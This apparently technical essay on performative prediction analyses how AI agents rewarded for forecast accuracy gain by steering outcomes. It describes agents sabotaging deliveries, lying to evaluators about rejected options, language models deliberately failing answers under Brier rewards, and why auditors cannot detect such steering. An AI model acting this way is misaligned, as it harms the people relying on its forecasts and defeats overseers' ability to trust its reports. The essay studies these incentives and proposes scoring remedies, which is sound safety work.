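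Oesterheld and colleagues see some safety value in a system that arrives at a fixed point without choosing it for its score. Its forecasts are honest, and the fixed point it reaches depends on where it started, not on any goal. They suggest that people could try to use such a system only where there is a single fixed point and it is good. The fixed point is guaranteed to be unique if the absolute value of f's slope never exceeds some constant below 1. The supplier example meets this condition because the slope is 0.5 everywhere, so each new forecast halves the distance to 0.6. But the condition does not guarantee that the fixed point is good. In the example, the 0.6 chance of late delivery is twice what it would have been if no forecast had been announced.

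### Stable forecasts

Retraining a model on recent data is similar to re-forecasting. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who founded the study of performative prediction in machine learning, called a model performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that result from using it. Retraining a stable model on those data leaves it unchanged.

For a single probability, a stable forecast is the same as a fixed point of f. If the newspaper announces p*, the chance of a run becomes f(p*). With that chance held fixed, the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is the true probability, f(p*), so the announced forecast is the best one exactly when p* = f(p*). Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same result for every scoring rule under which the true probability is the only forecast with the best expected score.

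Treating the chance as fixed makes stability easy to check, but the check can't show how well a different forecast would have done if it had been announced. Suppose the newspaper has settled on 0.9 and someone suggests that it should have been saying 0.1. Judged by the newspaper's own records, a forecast of 0.1 would have had an expected loss of 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73, so it looks much worse than 0.9. But if the newspaper had announced 0.1, its expected loss would have been 0.09. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that people collect while using such a model never provide evidence against it.

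Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that engineers can confirm a model is stable using only data from its own use. To confirm that no other model would do better, they have to know what would have happened if they had used each of the others.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining quickly leads to a stable model if similar models lead to similar data and the loss function has a suitable shape. Without these assumptions, retraining may never settle. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster who starts at 0.3 sees many cases and moves to 1, then sees few and moves to 0, and keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

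### Calibration without a continuous response

Sudden jumps are common in practice because people often act on thresholds. School counsellors, for example, may give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below some cut-off. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however the outcomes respond, including when they jump.

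Calibration here means passing a set of tests. Each test gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, based on the case's features and its forecast. The forecaster passes if the weighted average of outcome minus forecast is close to zero. A test that gives every case a weight of 1 checks whether events happen as often overall as the forecasts imply. A test that gives small suppliers a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 checks the same thing for small suppliers. An evaluator can make the requirement stricter by adding tests.

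The forecaster starts with an algorithm designed for a much harder problem, in which an opponent hears each forecast before choosing the outcome. Several such algorithms exist. Perdomo's example is one by Vovk and colleagues, which works roughly as follows.

1. Before each forecast, it adds up past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to similar cases and similar forecasts. It can do this sum for any forecast it might give next.
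2. If the sum is zero for some forecast, it gives that forecast. Past forecasts like it have been too high about as much as too low.
3. If the sum is positive even for a forecast of 1, it gives 1, since the outcome can't then exceed the forecast and add to the error. If the sum is negative even for a forecast of 0, it gives 0 for the same reason.

The opponent can still make individual forecasts wrong, but cannot make the errors accumulate in one direction. A world that reacts to forecasts is no harder to deal with than an opponent who can choose any outcome after hearing them, so the forecaster never needs to know f. This removes Palacio-Vera's objection to the 1954 model, at least for forecasters who can practise on many cases that respond in the same way.

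After n rounds of practice, the forecaster has one forecasting rule from each round and picks one at random for each new case. Perdomo proves that the error on every test shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much practice halves the error. With ten tests and a million rounds, his formula gives at least a 95% chance that the error on every test is below 0.013.

Choosing at random makes this possible even in the Covid-19 example, where every forecast is wrong. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time and announces 0.5 on heads and 0.501 on tails. Many cases follow every forecast of 0.5, and few follow every forecast of 0.501. Many cases therefore occur half the time, which almost matches the average forecast of 0.5005. A test that looked only at forecasts of exactly 0.5 would show that they are wrong. But the specific guarantees Perdomo derives cover tests whose weights vary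 continuously with the forecast, and such tests can't treat two almost identical forecasts very differently. So although his theorem doesn't require the world to respond smoothly to forecasts, these applications of it do require the evaluator to use smooth tests.

He then proves that calibrated forecasts are stable, provided the tests include suitable ones for each rival forecasting rule. As far as these tests can detect, outcomes behave as if drawn at random using the forecaster's own probabilities. Under a proper scoring rule, no rival rule has a better expected score on such outcomes than the probabilities that generated them. So no rival rule looks meaningfully better on the forecaster's record.

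### A calibrated forecaster with the worst possible score

Perdomo then shows how little this guarantees. In his counterexample, the chance of an event is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and 0.01 below it if the forecast is higher than 0.5, so no single forecast is exactly right. But a forecaster who tosses a coin between 0.5 and 0.501 comes extremely close to being calibrated. The chance is 0.51 after the first forecast and 0.491 after the second, which averages 0.5005, the same as the average forecast. By bringing the two forecasts closer together, the forecaster can make the error on any test with continuous weights as small as they like.

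| Forecast | Chance of the event | Expected Brier loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.214 |
| Coin toss between 0.5 and 0.501 | 0.51 or 0.491 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.166 |
| Always 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The calibrated forecaster has about the highest loss that any forecast could produce in this setting, and 25 times the lowest. Its forecasts also explain none of the variance, so they don't help distinguish the cases in which the event happens from those in which it doesn't. The event happens half the time, which gives it a variance of 0.25, and the evaluator's expected loss after hearing the forecasts is still 0.25.

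The forecaster states the chance of the event to within about 0.01, and so do the forecasters that always say 0 or always say 1. The constant forecasters score better because their announcements make the event almost impossible or almost certain, which shrinks the q(1 − q) term in the expected loss.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as predict them. That makes sense if people have chosen a loss function that reflects what they want to happen, which he discusses as an option. If the loss function measures only accuracy, the recommendation is risky, because a forecaster who always said 0 would have the same loss as one who always said 1, even if the event were something people want to avoid, such as a late delivery.

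### What an auditor can learn from the record

A long list of forecasts and outcomes may not show an auditor whether the forecaster only predicted the outcomes or also influenced them. In one town, the banks are so weak that the chance of a run is 0.9 whatever the newspaper prints. In another, depositors respond to the newspaper's forecast according to the bank-run formula, and the newspaper has settled on 0.9. Both newspapers always announce 0.9, and runs follow 90% of the time, so no statistical test can distinguish the two towns better than chance, however long the lists are. Perdomo remarks that someone looking at data like the second town's might think the forecaster was "just a great predictor".

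The auditor does not know what would have happened after a different forecast, or after none. In the first town, the chance of a run would still have been 0.9. In the second, a forecast of 0.1 would have reduced it to 0.1. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) defines the effect of a predictive model by comparing what happens when people use it with what happens when nobody does. The standard framework of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describes what happens under each possible model, but does not include a case without a model for comparison.

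Changes in the newspaper's forecasts could provide some of the missing information, but a newspaper that has reached a fixed point has no reason to change them. Its earlier forecasts might help if it kept a record of them. On its way to 0.9, the newspaper in the second town might have announced 0.7 when the true probability was 0.718. To distinguish a gap that small from random variation, the auditor would need roughly 2,500 similar banks with that forecast. Even then, the gap might only mean that the newspaper had slightly underestimated a risk it didn't affect.

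An agent that can act after it announces a forecast is even harder to audit. The bank-run formula has three fixed points because of how depositors respond. In the earlier supplier example, the saboteur and the expediter each bring the chance of lateness to whatever they have forecast. If an agent can do this for every forecast, then f(p) = p for all p, and every forecast is a fixed point. The saboteur's record would then look the same as that of an honest agent that had identified very unreliable suppliers.

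## Why an agent rewarded for accuracy steers outcomes

An agent that can make any forecast come true will score better on accuracy with some forecasts than with others. If an event has probability p, forecasting p gives an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even chance but only about 0.01 for a chance of 0.01 or 0.99. The agent therefore scores best by making the event almost certain to happen, or almost certain not to, and forecasting that. Steering means affecting an outcome because it raises one's accuracy score.

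Replacing Brier loss with another proper scoring rule does not remove the incentive to steer outcomes. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that strictly proper rules generally give better expected scores when the outcome is more predictable. For example, under such a rule that treats the two outcomes alike, a forecast of 0.5 gets the same score whatever happens. If the event has a 0.9 chance, an honest forecast of 0.9 must score better than that on average, or the forecaster would do just as well by saying 0.5. An agent that can influence the event can therefore improve its expected score by making the outcome more predictable.

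An agent gets the same score for a certain delay as for certain punctuality, so in practice it will often steer toward whichever is easier to bring about. A delivery arrives on time only if the supplier, the carrier and the customs office all do their part, while one cancelled booking can make it late. Suppose an agent can cut the chance of lateness to 0.05 at best but can raise it to 0.99. Its expected loss is 0.0475 at 0.05 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so it scores better by sabotaging the delivery than by helping it arrive on time.

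The accuracy test can make this worse, because it measures how much the evaluator's belief improves. Write p₀ for the belief before the agent speaks, p₁ for the belief afterwards and q for the final chance. Both beliefs face the same outcome, so the uncertainty term cancels and the agent's gain is

(p₀ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

If the evaluator ends up with a correct belief, the second term is zero and the gain is the squared difference between the original belief and the final chance. The agent therefore gains most by causing the outcome the evaluator least expected. Suppose the evaluator correctly believes a supplier has a 0.1 chance of being late. An agent that reports honestly and leaves the delivery alone has nothing to correct, so it earns zero. An agent that makes punctual delivery certain and says so earns 0.01, while one that makes lateness certain and says so earns 0.81. Buyers mostly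 order from suppliers they expect to deliver on time, so causing lateness usually earns the larger reward.

An agent can also steer outcomes by giving advice, if an evaluator chooses between policies by comparing the agent's forecasts for them, as in the Covid-19 example. Hudson recounts an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, shown here with Brier loss. One plan succeeds half the time and another succeeds a quarter of the time, and the evaluator picks whichever has the better forecast. If the agent is honest, the evaluator picks the first plan and the agent's expected loss is 0.25. If the agent falsely gives the first plan a 0.2 chance and honestly gives the second a 0.25 chance, the evaluator picks the second. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody tries the first plan, and the agent's expected loss is only 0.1875.

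### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually wrong

An agent with only partial influence over an outcome has a reason to misreport as well as to steer. In the earlier supplier example, announcing p makes the chance of lateness f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and the only correct forecast is 0.6. The expected Brier loss of announcing p is

(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The squared and cubed terms cancel, leaving a loss that falls steadily as p rises. The honest forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.24. A forecast of 1 has the lowest possible loss, 0.2, so the agent forecasts that the supplier will certainly be late. The true chance of a delay is then 0.8, which is lower than the agent forecast but higher than the 0.6 that would have followed an honest forecast.

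The agent gains by misreporting because a small error adds very little to its penalty. If it announces 0.61 instead of 0.6, the chance rises to 0.605. The error of 0.005 is squared, so it adds only 0.000025 to the expected penalty, while the uncertainty term, q(1 − q), falls by 0.001025, 41 times as much. The same reasoning applies at nearly every fixed point. The exceptions are points where the chance is exactly 0.5, because a small push in either direction barely reduces the uncertainty, and points where changing the forecast slightly doesn't change the chance.

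The performative optimum is the forecast with the best expected score once its own effect on the outcome is counted. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and a fixed point, meaning that it matches the chance it produces. They also show that the optimum can differ from the fixed point even when the response function dampens the forecast's influence. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any chance between 0 and 1, they construct such a function whose only fixed point is that chance, yet some other forecast scores better.

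In the bank-run example, the best correct forecasts have an expected loss of 0.09. If the newspaper instead announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run becomes 0.946 and its expected loss falls to 0.054. Its best option that keeps most banks safe is to announce a chance of about 0.03, which gives a loss of about 0.078. A newspaper that wanted only a good score would therefore cause runs at about 95 banks in 100, although it could have made a correct forecast that led to runs at only 10.

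The error in the best-scoring forecast depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome, which the slope of f measures. The table varies this slope while keeping 0.6 available as a correct forecast.

| Slope of f | Best-scoring forecast | Chance that follows | Error | Expected Brier loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.6125 | 0.601 | 0.011 | 0.2399 |
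| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the slope rises, the error first grows and then shrinks, while the score keeps improving. At a slope of 1, the agent has complete control over the outcome and its forecasts are all honest. An evaluator who checked only for inaccurate forecasts would therefore catch an agent with moderate influence but miss one with complete control.

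In one model, fines reduce misreporting but usually cannot eliminate it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a case in which the true chance starts at some value and drifts part of the way towards the forecast, and an auditor may fine the expert for straying from the starting value, which is the honest forecast. With a start of 0.6 and a drift of one half, this gives the same formula as the supplier example. If the expected fine is the squared distance from 0.6, the expert's best forecast falls from 1 to 0.65. If the fine is ten times as large, it falls to 0.605. Chan proves that under a strictly proper rule no fine of this kind, however large, brings the best forecast to the honest value, except where that value is 0, 0.5 or 1. The auditor would also have to know the honest value, and so might not need the expert.

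### Whether a better scoring rule can keep forecasts honest

Oesterheld and colleagues find an upper limit on the error of the performative optimum. It is the influence of the forecast, multiplied by how quickly the best attainable score improves as the event becomes more predictable, and divided by how sharply the rule punishes a misreport. For Brier loss and a single probability, this simplifies to

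error ≤ slope of f × distance of the forecast from 0.5.

If the slope never exceeds 0.1, the best-scoring forecast is never off by more than 0.05. If the slope can reach 0.5, the limit is 0.25. In the paper's calculations with two outcomes and straight-line responses, the largest error equaled this limit for every slope up to 0.5.

Given the formula, one remedy is a rule that penalizes misreports more heavily relative to its reward for predictability. For events with two outcomes, if the designer knows a ceiling on the forecast's influence, some proper rule makes the error as small as the designer likes. The rules that Oesterheld and colleagues use have penalties that grow exponentially with the probability. In the supplier example, a rule of this type can lower the agent's announcement from 1 to 0.62, when the true chance is 0.61.

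But that rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. A given small misreport lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. A human expert paid by this rule would earn a great deal for care near two thirds and almost nothing for care near one half, and an AI model trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

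Such a rule also does nothing to secure a good outcome. When there are several fixed points, the agent still does best near the highest or lowest one, depending on the rule. Under a rule whose penalties rise with the chance of a bank run, for example, the newspaper would announce a probability slightly above 0.9. It would be nearly honest, but about nine in ten banks would suffer a run.

For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence is slight, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee still grows at least in proportion to that influence. Roughly, the difficulty is that a forecaster can misreport in more directions. With two outcomes, a forecaster can only misreport up or down, and the designer can make the rule steep along that one line. With three, forecasts fill a triangle, and making the rule steeper in one direction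 increases the reward for pushing the outcome that way. The forecaster may be able to do this by misreporting in another direction, where the penalty has not increased as much.

To estimate the typical size of the error, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of events with five outcomes. For each simulated world, they randomly drew the probabilities that would result if the forecaster announced each outcome as certain, and blended these for mixed forecasts. They then searched for the forecast with the best expected Brier score. Of 1,000 worlds, 52 took too long to solve. In the other 948, the mean distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, and the median was 0.076. These distances cover all five probabilities, so an error of 0.1 might mean overstating one outcome's probability by 0.07 and understating another's by the same amount.

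That is a moderate error, enough to mislead someone deciding whether a 10% risk is acceptable. The forecasts were further from the fixed point, by 0.152 on average, because a misreport also changes the outcome. The simulation shows that the effect isn't confined to specially constructed examples, but because its worlds are random, it is weak evidence of how much influence a real forecaster has.

### From an incentive to a behaviour

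So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows its own influence and chooses its forecasts to improve its score. A trained system may do neither. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way, which it may not do if the behaviour is hard to learn or other rewards outweigh it.

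The incentive to steer outcomes doesn't arise in much ordinary training. When developers train a model to forecast past deliveries, the outcomes are already in the records. The model's output can't change them, so steering never improves the model's score and training doesn't reinforce it.

Hudson lists four ways in which a system might come to steer even though nobody trained it to take account of its effect on outcomes:

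1. The system searches over possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score. Its developers may have built it to do this, or it may have learned to.
2. Some pressure other than the usual training favours systems that steer. Developers might repeatedly copy the models with the best records, or customers might buy from whichever company has the best record.
3. The system learns from historical data to seek accuracy, and then generalizes in an unwanted way when people deploy it somewhere it knows it can affect the result.
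4. Developers build powerful models by some method that doesn't adjust them step by step along a gradient, as current methods do.

The second route doesn't require the system to understand anything. If a company runs a hundred purchasing agents and keeps the ten with the best forecasting records, it will tend to keep any that happen to delay orders they predicted would arrive late.

Reinforcement learning may teach an agent to steer outcomes without any of these detours. It makes a system more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. If an agent states a forecast, sends some emails and receives an accuracy score, all within one training episode, training reinforces whatever combination of forecast and emails scored well, whether the emails uncovered information or changed the delivery date.

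### Early tests with small learners

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to see which training methods reveal such incentives. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the sensible prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts a worse score now in exchange for a more predictable world later.

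The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages zero per round, and one that always defects averages minus one half. The researchers train the agent to care only about the current round, so they want it to defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it shows the agent is improving its own future circumstances.

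Plain learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, although the score they received had not changed.

One reason is that selection between copies can cover a longer period than each copy's own training. But failures occurred even when selection was based only on the latest round. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is benefiting from that earlier choice when selection happens. The same correlation caused failures in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, even without a population. In three runs out of five, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. So training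 a system only on immediate rewards doesn't guarantee that it will ignore its effect on the future.

Krueger and colleagues propose a countermeasure called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. A learner that has made its environment more predictable soon leaves it, and another learner benefits. Context swapping restored nearly normal behaviour in both tests, except that agents in the second test still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the population was only ten learners and selection happened after every step.

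It did not work well in a more lifelike simulation of news recommendation, where a recommender chose which type of article to put at the top and was scored on predicting clicks. Seeing an article made a user more interested in that type, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often, so some change in the audience was inevitable. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so weak predictors did not seem able to exploit the opportunity.

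These 2020 experiments used tiny learners, one with a single adjustable number. They showed that a change in training method can bring out steering while the score stays the same. Context swapping removes only benefits that arrive after the swap, so an agent that forecasts a late delivery, causes it and collects its score on the same order would keep the whole benefit.

Hudson later ran a toy experiment on steering through advice. A small neural network forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision maker usually took the ones that looked best. The training deliberately accounted for how forecasts changed the decision. The network became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but after an early improvement it became much less accurate across all eight actions. The decision maker's results stopped improving when this decline began. The experiment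 confirms that the reasoning about the two plans holds when a system has to learn the behaviour, but it doesn't show that systems learn it when nobody builds the forecasts' effect on decisions into their training.

### Language models that fail on purpose

The most direct evidence from language models comes from training them to report their confidence. The model answers a question and gives the probability that its answer is right. It is then forecasting an outcome it controls completely, because it can always give a wrong answer.

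Suppose the model has a 0.7 chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries its best and reports a confidence of 0.7, its expected Brier loss is 0.21. If it writes nonsense and reports a confidence of 0, its loss is zero. A correct answer with full confidence would score equally well, but that requires knowing the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warned that training on calibration alone could lead models to give wrong answers on purpose and report no confidence in them.

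Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that an agent rewarded for accuracy can steer outcomes. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with about three billion parameters on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied documents. The model solved 95% of the easy problems in one mathematics collection when it was rewarded for correct answers, but almost none when it was rewarded only on the Brier score. It was failing problems that it could otherwise solve, so it had not become honest about the limits of its knowledge.

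The researchers also tried rewards that combined correctness with accurate confidence. The table gives the share of correct answers on document questions with some of the documents removed.

| Reward during training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point for a correct answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| The same, minus the Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| The same, minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
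| Minus the Brier loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If the model has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly, the reward in the second row averages p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so becoming more accurate always increases the average reward. Damani and colleagues had already proved this. In their experiment, a model trained with this reward answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for one trained on correctness alone, and its stated confidence became far more accurate. In the third row, the average is p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model does better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. This fits the results, in which accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Towards the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

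But the incentive did not always produce the behaviour. With the same doubled penalty, accuracy fell to almost zero on one mathematics collection but barely changed on another, even for hard problems that the model usually got wrong. A developer who checked only the second collection would have concluded that the reward was safe. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when the behaviour appears.

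The successful reward worked because the developers could say which outcome they wanted. The model still has a strong incentive to influence the outcome, but toward correct answers. A buyer could likewise add a bonus for punctual delivery, and an agent would then prefer speeding up a delivery to sabotaging it. Designing such a reward is harder when the evaluator has no settled preference, or has one that nobody can write down as a score.

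These results resemble the saboteur's case, but the setting was simpler. The models were small and forecast the correctness of their own answers, which they could deliberately get wrong in the same response as the forecast. Delaying a supplier's shipment involves other people, several steps and some risk of discovery.

A model might also forecast and affect its own wider behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested self-prediction on nine evaluations, such as whether a model gives in to pushback, and found almost no correlation (0.04) between what models said about themselves and what they did. Further training on a record of a model's own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour being predicted. That change could be an ordinary side effect of extra training. It would count as steering only if the behaviour moved towards the model's predictions because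 that improved the score.

### Whether current agents could do it, and whether they do

An agent needs some skill to steer an evaluator's belief and the world together. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) measured a good part of that skill in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They gave six language models 600 tasks in which the model had to make simulated characters believe particular things without talking to them. The model could move objects, change the objects' settings and send characters from room to room. Characters believed only what they had seen.

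Some goals called for false beliefs. To make Olivia think that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception, the model can let her see it in the break room, send her away and then move it. Other goals called for true beliefs, for example that Liam correctly believes Ava is in the break room. The model meets such a goal by arranging the facts and making sure the right character sees them. This is very close to what the expediter and the saboteur do, because the agent starts with a specified belief and makes the world match it.

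GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, completed about 80% of the tasks, both overall and on the false-belief tasks alone. On the false-belief tasks, the human participants completed 55% and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 48%. The 40 participants had passed two practice tasks, and they used a visual interface because people had done poorly with text alone. The humans and every model did better with true beliefs than with false ones.

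Slater and colleagues call that last result a positive sign because it suggests that models are better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. The result is less comforting for performative influence. An agent that makes a forecast come true leaves its evaluator with a true belief, so its task resembles the honest tasks that models seem to do better.

The environment was also easier than a real one, because characters went wherever the model sent them and never acted on their own. A real supplier may ignore an email or ask why the buyer wants a delay. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. More importantly, the researchers assigned every goal, so their results show what the models can do when told to. They say they have no evidence about when a model would try to create a false belief without being told to.

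Small language models trained only on accuracy learn to spoil their own answers, and larger ones can arrange a simulated world to produce a chosen belief. None of these studies rewarded a capable agent for accurate forecasts about outside events while also giving it the tools to affect them, so how often such agents steer outcomes is still unmeasured.

An experiment could measure this steering fairly directly. Researchers would train two groups of agents to forecast deliveries in a simulated market, giving both the same tools for contacting suppliers. One group would be rewarded for accuracy and the other for something unrelated to the outcome, such as clear writing. Another set of markets would run with no agent. If 30% of deliveries were late in the markets without agents, but nearly all or nearly none were late in the first group's markets, matching that group's forecasts, the agents would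 have been changing the outcomes. Comparing the first group with the second would indicate whether the reward for accuracy was the reason.

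## Scoring arrangements that remove the reward for steering

The previous section showed how an agent can steer outcomes by giving advice. If an evaluator asks what would follow from each option and chooses the one with the most favorable forecast, an agent rewarded for accuracy has a reason to give unfavorable forecasts for options whose results are hard to predict.

Suppose a buyer can ship goods by road, with a 0.5 chance of arriving on time, or by rail, with a 0.25 chance. These are the numbers from Othman and Sandholm's example in the previous section. In the original version, the agent's score is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. If the agent is honest, the buyer chooses road and the agent's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the agent says road has a 0.2 chance and is honest about rail,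 the buyer chooses rail and the agent's expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, or −0.56. The lie improves the agent's score and halves the buyer's chance of getting the goods on time.

In Hudson's medical example, extra hospital care would lower a patient's chance of dying from 90% to 20%. If the forecaster is honest, the doctors provide this care and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster instead says that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the doctors withhold it. The forecast of 90% without extra care is then correct, and its expected loss is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

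In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer write that the economist Robin Hanson and others had proposed running a prediction market for each option and cancelling the bets on options the decision maker doesn't take. They say that, as far as they know, Othman and Sandholm were the first to point out the problem with the incentives.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that when there is a single agent and the evaluator always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both that the evaluator takes the best option and that the agent scores highest by describing that option honestly. A symmetric rule treats good and bad outcomes alike, so a predictable failure scores as well as a predictable success. The evaluator also never sees what the other options would have produced.

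*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) reports that simulated learning agents can discover this kind of manipulation. When a single agent advised a decision maker who always took the action that looked best, it learned different strategies depending on its initial settings. Some were roughly honest, and others resembled the manipulation that Othman and Sandholm had expected.

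How the evaluator chooses also matters. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the evaluator might respond to forecasts in any way, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee an honest forecast even for the option the evaluator takes. In their proof, the evaluator takes the less predictable option whenever the forecasts are close to the truth, so the agent scores better by forecasting inaccurately.

To avoid Othman and Sandholm's result, an evaluator has to choose partly at random, say which outcomes are good, or consult more than one agent.

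### Choosing partly at random

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed the random approach in 2011. For the buyer, it works as follows.

1. The agent forecasts the chance of punctual delivery by road and by rail.
2. The buyer uses the better-looking option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.
3. After the delivery, the buyer scores the forecast for the option they used, and divides that score by the probability with which they chose it.

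The buyer scores the forecast for the less attractive option only a tenth of the time, but multiplies that score by ten. Each forecast therefore counts once on average, whatever the agent says about the other option. An honest agent expects to score −0.69 for road and −0.56 for rail, about −1.26 in total. If it says 0.2 for road, it expects a total of −1.48, so the lie now lowers its expected score.

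The score has to be divided because, if the buyer chose at random but used ordinary scores, the same lie would score higher on average (−0.60) than honesty (−0.68).

*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) explains that Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is the single best policy in such a market if and only if the decision maker has some chance of choosing each option. For the buyer here, this lowers the chance of punctual delivery only modestly, from 0.5 to 0.475. But a hospital would sometimes have to withhold care that it believed would save a patient. Hudson doubts that people could commit themselves to very bad actions, or that they would know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Making the bad actions rarer doesn't solve this. If the hospital withholds care once in a thousand cases, it has to multiply the score in those cases by a thousand,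 and an AI system would need a great deal of training data to learn from such rare and extreme scores.

The random approach also corrects only the score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* notes, in a review of this line of work, that the approach isn't available when the agent has its own stake in the decision. An agent that wants the buyer to choose rail for reasons unrelated to its score may still lie.

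The creditworthiness study describes a way to avoid deliberate randomness. Several people report their beliefs at the same time without seeing each other's reports, so none of them can be sure which decision will follow from their own report. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty can replace the random choice, and the evaluator can always take the option that looks best. The method might not work with copies of one AI model, because they may be able to guess each other's reports.

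### Paying the agent by results

Oesterheld and Conitzer drop the requirement that the score treat good and bad outcomes alike. In their scheme, the agent recommends an option, the evaluator follows the recommendation, and the agent receives shares in the result.

Suppose a share pays one point if the goods arrive on time. The buyer sells the agent fractions of a share at a price that rises steadily from zero to one point per share as the agent buys more. If the agent recommends road, it buys until the price reaches 0.5, because any further fraction would cost more than it is worth. Its half share has an expected value of 0.25 and costs 0.125, so it expects a profit of 0.125. If it recommends rail, it buys a quarter share and expects a profit of only about 0.03. It therefore recommends road, and by stopping at half a share it reveals that the chance of on-time delivery is 0.5.

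The reward described in the previous section, one point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss, kept language models trying to answer correctly. If y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, that reward equals 2py − p². This is twice the share scheme's reward of py − p²/2, so the two rules differ only in scale.

With more than two outcomes, the agent reveals much less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme that always encourages the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about that recommendation and its expected value to the evaluator. It can't reward an honest estimate of, for example, the chance that the goods will be exactly a week late. They show why with a case in which the best action leads to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under their version of the Brier score, in which higher is better, an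 honest forecast earns 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the agent recommends the bad one.

Boeken and colleagues show how to recover some of this detail if the evaluator knows a minimum difference in value between the options. The evaluator pays the agent the value of the result, plus an accuracy bonus too small to make up for choosing a worse option. Road is worth 0.25 more than rail to the buyer, for example, so the buyer could add a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss). The agent then expects 0.65 for honestly recommending road and about 0.41 for steering the buyer to rail. If road were only 0.01 better, the bonus would have to be tiny, and the agent would have little reason to forecast carefully.

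Rewarding an agent for results also conflicts with the accuracy test's aim of crediting the agent for how much it improves a belief. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's general setting with several experts, the evaluator can't reward experts for improvement without distorting their recommendations. An expert who confirms the existing plan must get the same reward as one who overturns it if both expect equally good results.

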